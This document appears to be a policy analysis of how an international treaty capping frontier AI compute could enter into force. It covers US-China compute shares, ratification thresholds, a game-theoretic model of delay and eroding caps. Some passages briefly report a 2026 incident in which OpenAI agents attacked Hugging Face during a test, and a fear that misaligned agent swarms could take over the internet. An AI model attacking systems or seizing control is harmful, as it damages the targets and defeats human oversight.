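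A party could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice, twice what the test ban treaty would require. During those twelve months, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other governments could still take protective actions if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

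A small country might have to accept these terms, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China dismantle its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention that governments could add stronger safeguards, either by giving each founding member a switch that could permanently shut down the other's chips or by having both place important data centres in third countries.

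The agreement would also set a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that never joined, a trade limit like the Montreal Protocol's. The United States and China could not impose this by themselves, because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of one essential type of chip-making machine, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch government could ratify the agreement, but Taiwan probably could not, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. MIRI therefore suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear materials.

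### What could come before a treaty

MIRI does not expect governments to start with the full agreement. It describes six stages as one possible path:

| Stage | What governments would do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips |
| 2 | They set up secure communication channels, disclose their most consequential systems to each other and give notice of large training runs |
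| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them |
| 4 | The formal agreement begins, with other countries joining |
| 5 | Governments work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe |
| 6 | They develop it with safeguards |

The first two stages rely on declarations and voluntary disclosure, which need no entry-into-force clause. By the time such a clause mattered, the two countries would have agreed on much of the substance, as the three nuclear powers had before the 1963 test ban. MIRI sets no dates for the stages and calls the sequence hypothetical.

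Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would prohibit. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap, which would ban the development of AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing power. Governments would later negotiate an agency to enforce the treaty, so the main prohibition would not have to wait for them to agree on one.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Companies could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Whether each large project could continue would therefore depend on regulators' judgement, whereas enforcing a fixed cap would mostly require measuring the computing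 used.

The Council of Europe convention is the only official step that is a treaty. For now, the European Union and the other signatories have only a duty not to defeat its purpose. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but both cover only non-military uses and cannot impose obligations. According to The Loop, a UN effort is unlikely to lead to a binding treaty. It compares such an effort to the nuclear weapons ban, which the states it targets have refused to join.

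The United States and China announced their own dialogue on AI in September 2026. It is not binding either, and neither the US Senate nor any other legislature has to ratify it. On MIRI's path, such regular talks would belong to the first two stages, before the two governments begin negotiating limits.

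## What the findings imply for an agreement on frontier AI

No government has signed or ratified a treaty that limits frontier AI, so everything below is inferred from other kinds of treaty, from models and from current figures on the AI industry. Some of these inferences are arithmetic and hold as long as the figures remain accurate. The rest depend on how closely AI resembles nuclear testing or nerve gas, and there is no good way to measure that.

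### Which states the agreement could not do without

A compute cap would achieve very little without the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group, puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The American share may still be rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent of new supply each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

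China has far fewer chips than the United States, but its models are not far behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should put them about thirteen months ahead, but Epoch measures the gap at about seven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes the difference to "drafting", a term from cycling for riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), reuse proven techniques, and buy training data that has become cheaper.

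If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep a lead, though a smaller one.

This argument works for a slowdown but not for a long halt. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies might catch up in seven to fourteen months. The present gap is seven months, and ChinaTalk expects it would be roughly fourteen if Chinese companies had nobody to follow. This crude estimate suggests that China's consent matters more the longer a limit is meant to last. MIRI's draft has no end date, so it would need both countries.

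Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because China cannot yet replace TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, or the Dutch machines TSMC uses. Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Heffernan's market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the chips from China's main foundry work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

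The two suppliers could make an agreement between the United States and China much easier to enforce, but they could not replace one. In theory, they could slow AI development everywhere by refusing to sell, but Taiwan seems unlikely to cut off American companies because it relies on American arms for its defence.

### Who could block a threshold weighted by computing power

Negotiators might copy the Paris Agreement and require ratification by states with a certain share of the world's AI computing power. The table shows who could then block the treaty. Its second column uses Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of this computing power, Europe 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent.

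| | Supply since 2022 | Forecast for 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 69% |
| China | 10% | 15% |
| All other states | 18% | 16% |
| The United States alone can block if the required share is above | 28% | 31% |
| China alone can block if it is above | 90% | 85% |
| The two can block by both staying out if it is above | 18% | 16% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because one shows where chips ended up and the other shows who owns them, but both lead to much the same conclusion. With a requirement of 55 per cent, as in the Paris Agreement, the United States would have a veto and could also meet the requirement by itself, so China's decision would not affect whether it was met.

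Negotiators would have to set the share above 90 per cent to make China's ratification necessary. At 91 per cent, any group of states with more than 9 per cent, only half of what the other states hold, could also block the treaty. Negotiators who want to require both countries to ratify should name them in the treaty.

Weights based on computing power would also quickly become outdated. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the chips that existed when governments adopted a treaty would provide about 3 per cent of world capacity three years later. A share fixed at adoption could then give a state far too much or too little influence, as Russia's 1990 emissions did under the Kyoto Protocol.

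Updating the shares would require figures that governments trust. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. But its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and China has little reason to declare smuggled chips. Counting chips instead of computing power would not help much. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill, because its chips are weaker.

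### What a lead in AI does to the waiting game

In a waiting game over the terms of an AI treaty, the United States might want limits that preserve its lead, and China might want limits that let it catch up. As before, a state that holds out loses r(V − c) a year, where V is the value to that state of a treaty on the terms it prefers, c is the loss from accepting the other state's terms, and r is the discount rate.

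Suppose now that each state also gains g a year by remaining unbound. Holding out then costs it only r(V − c) − g, so the rate at which each state gives way falls to

h = (r(V − c) − g)/c.

With V = 20, c = 10 and r = 0.05, a g of 0.25 cuts h from 0.05 to 0.025, which doubles the expected delay, 1/(2h), from ten years to twenty. At a g of 0.5, h is zero and neither state ever gives way, although if waiting gained it nothing, each would still prefer the other's terms to no treaty. The table shows the expected delay for other values.

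| Yearly gain from remaining unbound (g) | V = 20 | V = 30 | V = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.25 | 20 years | 6.7 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 | Never | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1 | Never | Never | 10 years |

American leaders talk as if g were very large. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The commercial gain is easier to see, as Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

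The military gain is much less certain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in the best models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and logistics would count for so little. Nobody has given a convincing quantitative answer. Predictions of delay, though, should rest on the gain that governments believe in. China can also believe in it while behind, because staying outside an agreement preserves its chance of catching up.

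Fear of a shared catastrophe has the opposite effect because it raises V. At a g of 0.5, raising V from 20 to 30 cuts the expected delay from forever to ten years. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. This outcome ends if the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut.

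The fear has to be mutual, because a calm government can hold out for better terms from a frightened one. A frightening event can raise g along with V. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A government could take this as a warning about losing control, or as a demonstration of what such a swarm could do to an enemy. An incident is most likely to help if it harms the country that built the system, because the system is then harder to see as a weapon.

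### How waiting erodes a fixed cap

A compute cap becomes less restrictive over time, unlike a ban on nuclear tests, because training methods keep improving. If they improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI uses, then three years after signature a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that required 27 times as much compute at signature.

The table applies the same rate to the time that four earlier treaties took to enter into force.

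| If the treaty waited as long as | Years | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one at adoption of | Cap needed to keep the original effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Agreement | 0.9 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| High Seas Treaty | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²² |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4.7 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Kyoto Protocol | 7.2 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |

The rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year (range 1.8 to 5.3), so over three years the permitted capability would grow as if the cap had risen 23-fold (range 6 to almost 150). Those data predate the use of AI to do much of the research. In *We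 Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. If he is right, the older estimates may understate the current rate.

MIRI's draft treaty would not limit efficiency research until it entered into force, so its cap would weaken fastest while governments waited for that to happen.

Negotiators could write in a cap that falls each year from the date of adoption, which would work for a few years. But a cap falling by a factor of three a year would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The largest clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could do that much computation in about a week, so inspectors would miss many of the machines able to break the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI methods could make their agreement less effective,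 and think it would be sufficient "if implemented today". If it took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention, negotiators would probably need a different agreement.

### Who should move first

Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants the United States and China to lead. The coalition is named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Even if a hundred nations signed a perfect treaty, he writes, "it won't matter unless the US-China sign it as well". The figures on computing power support his view that the United States must sign, and that China must too if the limit is meant to last.

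The strongest objection is that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a treaty on frontier AI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea and China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

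These statements show that a treaty is not close, but they are weak evidence about what either government would accept in two years. Singer expects that China's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments did announce their dialogue later that month. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had warned against expecting a treaty from the dialogue but urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

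Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies before a deal with China, though he does not insist on this order. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation and expand it internationally, partly because slower American progress would also slow China.

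The New Indian Express points out a tension in Amodei's version, which asks the United States to slow down but also to widen its lead by tightening controls on chips and distillation. Tighter controls make the American terms worse for China, which raises c in the waiting game. If c rose from 10 to 15, with V still at 20 and no gain from remaining unbound, the expected delay would grow from ten years to thirty. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Lorenzo Falcucci adds that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".

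Salib and Goldstein want the United States to use the "threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. If the threat would end when China agreed, it would reduce what China gains by remaining unbound, which should shorten the wait for its agreement. Controls that would stay in place whatever China did give it no reason to agree, so whether China can end the controls by agreeing matters more than how strict they are.

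A coalition without either country would be much weaker. It could cover at most 18 per cent of computing power, and its main leverage would be Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. It could still set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, which would have some value even with few members, as a human rights treaty does.

The case for a broad treaty that needs few ratifications to enter into force comes mostly from other fields. Johnson argued that a test ban in force would have put more pressure on the states outside it, and China joined the High Seas Treaty once its start date was certain. But the Council of Europe's AI convention has one of the lowest thresholds possible and still has only one ratification. Pressure on major states also worked best when staying out put them at a disadvantage. Forty countries with few chips have little to withhold from the United States,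 and Guerreschi's remark about a hundred nations applies fully to them.

### Are treaties simply too slow?

Many people in the industry think no treaty could arrive in time. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. No multilateral treaty with serious obligations has gone from first talks to entry into force that quickly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to the most advanced AI, and proposes other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

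Companies can make promises faster than the United States can ratify a treaty, which requires the votes of sixty-seven senators. Anthropic committed at once to giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express.

Endorsing an essay is much easier than slowing down, however. Leicht and Singer note that companies have not agreed on what a "paced" rate of development would mean or how to check it. Leicht adds that almost as much risk remains if one major developer stays out. American antitrust law may also forbid competitors from agreeing to limit their progress, and Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports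 that Anthropic itself has concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to take part. Voluntary coordination therefore has the same free-riding problem as a treaty, with fewer ways to punish a defector.

The claim that treaties are too slow also conflates the time it takes to negotiate a treaty with the time it takes to bring it into force. The 1963 test ban and the Paris Agreement both entered into force less than a year after negotiations ended, so ratification can be quick once major states agree on the substance. Reaching that agreement usually takes longer, and an informal deal between governments would require it too, so the main step it would avoid is the US Senate vote.

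Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Company commitments might provide some of that time, but they are a poor way to maintain a limit for a decade.

### What the evidence favours

The findings most strongly support having the United States and China settle the main terms before a treaty opens for signature. The major states did this for the 1963 test ban and largely did it for the chemical weapons treaty, but not for the comprehensive test ban. Although these treaties differ greatly, entry into force was consistently faster when the major states had agreed on the main terms first. This may be partly because the treaties that took effect quickly required little of those states, whereas a compute cap would require a great deal.

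The case for naming only those two states in the threshold for a cap is also fairly strong. Naming a state gives it a veto, but this does little harm if the cap would be pointless without that state. Each additional name makes entry into force less likely. With the 95 per cent chance per state used earlier, two named states would both ratify 90 per cent of the time, while ten would all ratify 60 per cent of the time. The Netherlands and Taiwan could support the agreement through their export rules without being named.

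Measures that are useful even if the two countries don't join, such as accident reports and shared methods for testing models, belong in a separate agreement that enters into force after a few ratifications, so that they don't have to wait for the cap. The evidence for this approach is moderate. Environmental treaties often separate a general framework from later limits, but nobody has shown that splitting an agreement makes the harder part arrive sooner.

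The numerical cap should decrease on a schedule that starts at adoption, and a technical body should be able to adjust it. The case for lowering the cap is strong because a fixed cap becomes weaker at any plausible rate of progress, but the right schedule is much less certain. If negotiators assumed progress by a factor of three a year and the true factor was 1.8, the cap would be more than four times too strict after three years.

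Governments should also begin verification before the treaty is in force. The test ban's monitoring network is good evidence that they can, since it operates even though that treaty is not in force. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI, but it is less clear whether these would work. Seismic stations can detect an explosion from another continent, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions, according to The New Indian Express. Inspectors would need access to the building or the chips, and few governments will grant that to a body with no legal powers.

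The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention provide moderate evidence that restricting trade with states that stay out encourages them to join. Trade limits may suit AI better than most subjects because so few companies make AI chips. They would put pressure on countries that import chips, including China for as long as Huawei remains far behind the leading chip companies, but would do little to bring in the United States, whose companies design and buy most of the chips.

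Governments could also make the first agreement short-term, though this option is more speculative because its support is almost entirely theoretical. Fearon's model implies that states fight less over terms that will soon expire. Suppose a renewable two-year limit were worth only half as much to each government, so that V fell to 10, but each lost only 2 by accepting the other side's terms. If neither gained from remaining unbound, the expected delay would fall from ten years to two and a half. However, governments would have to negotiate again before the two years were up, and either could use the deadline to demand more.
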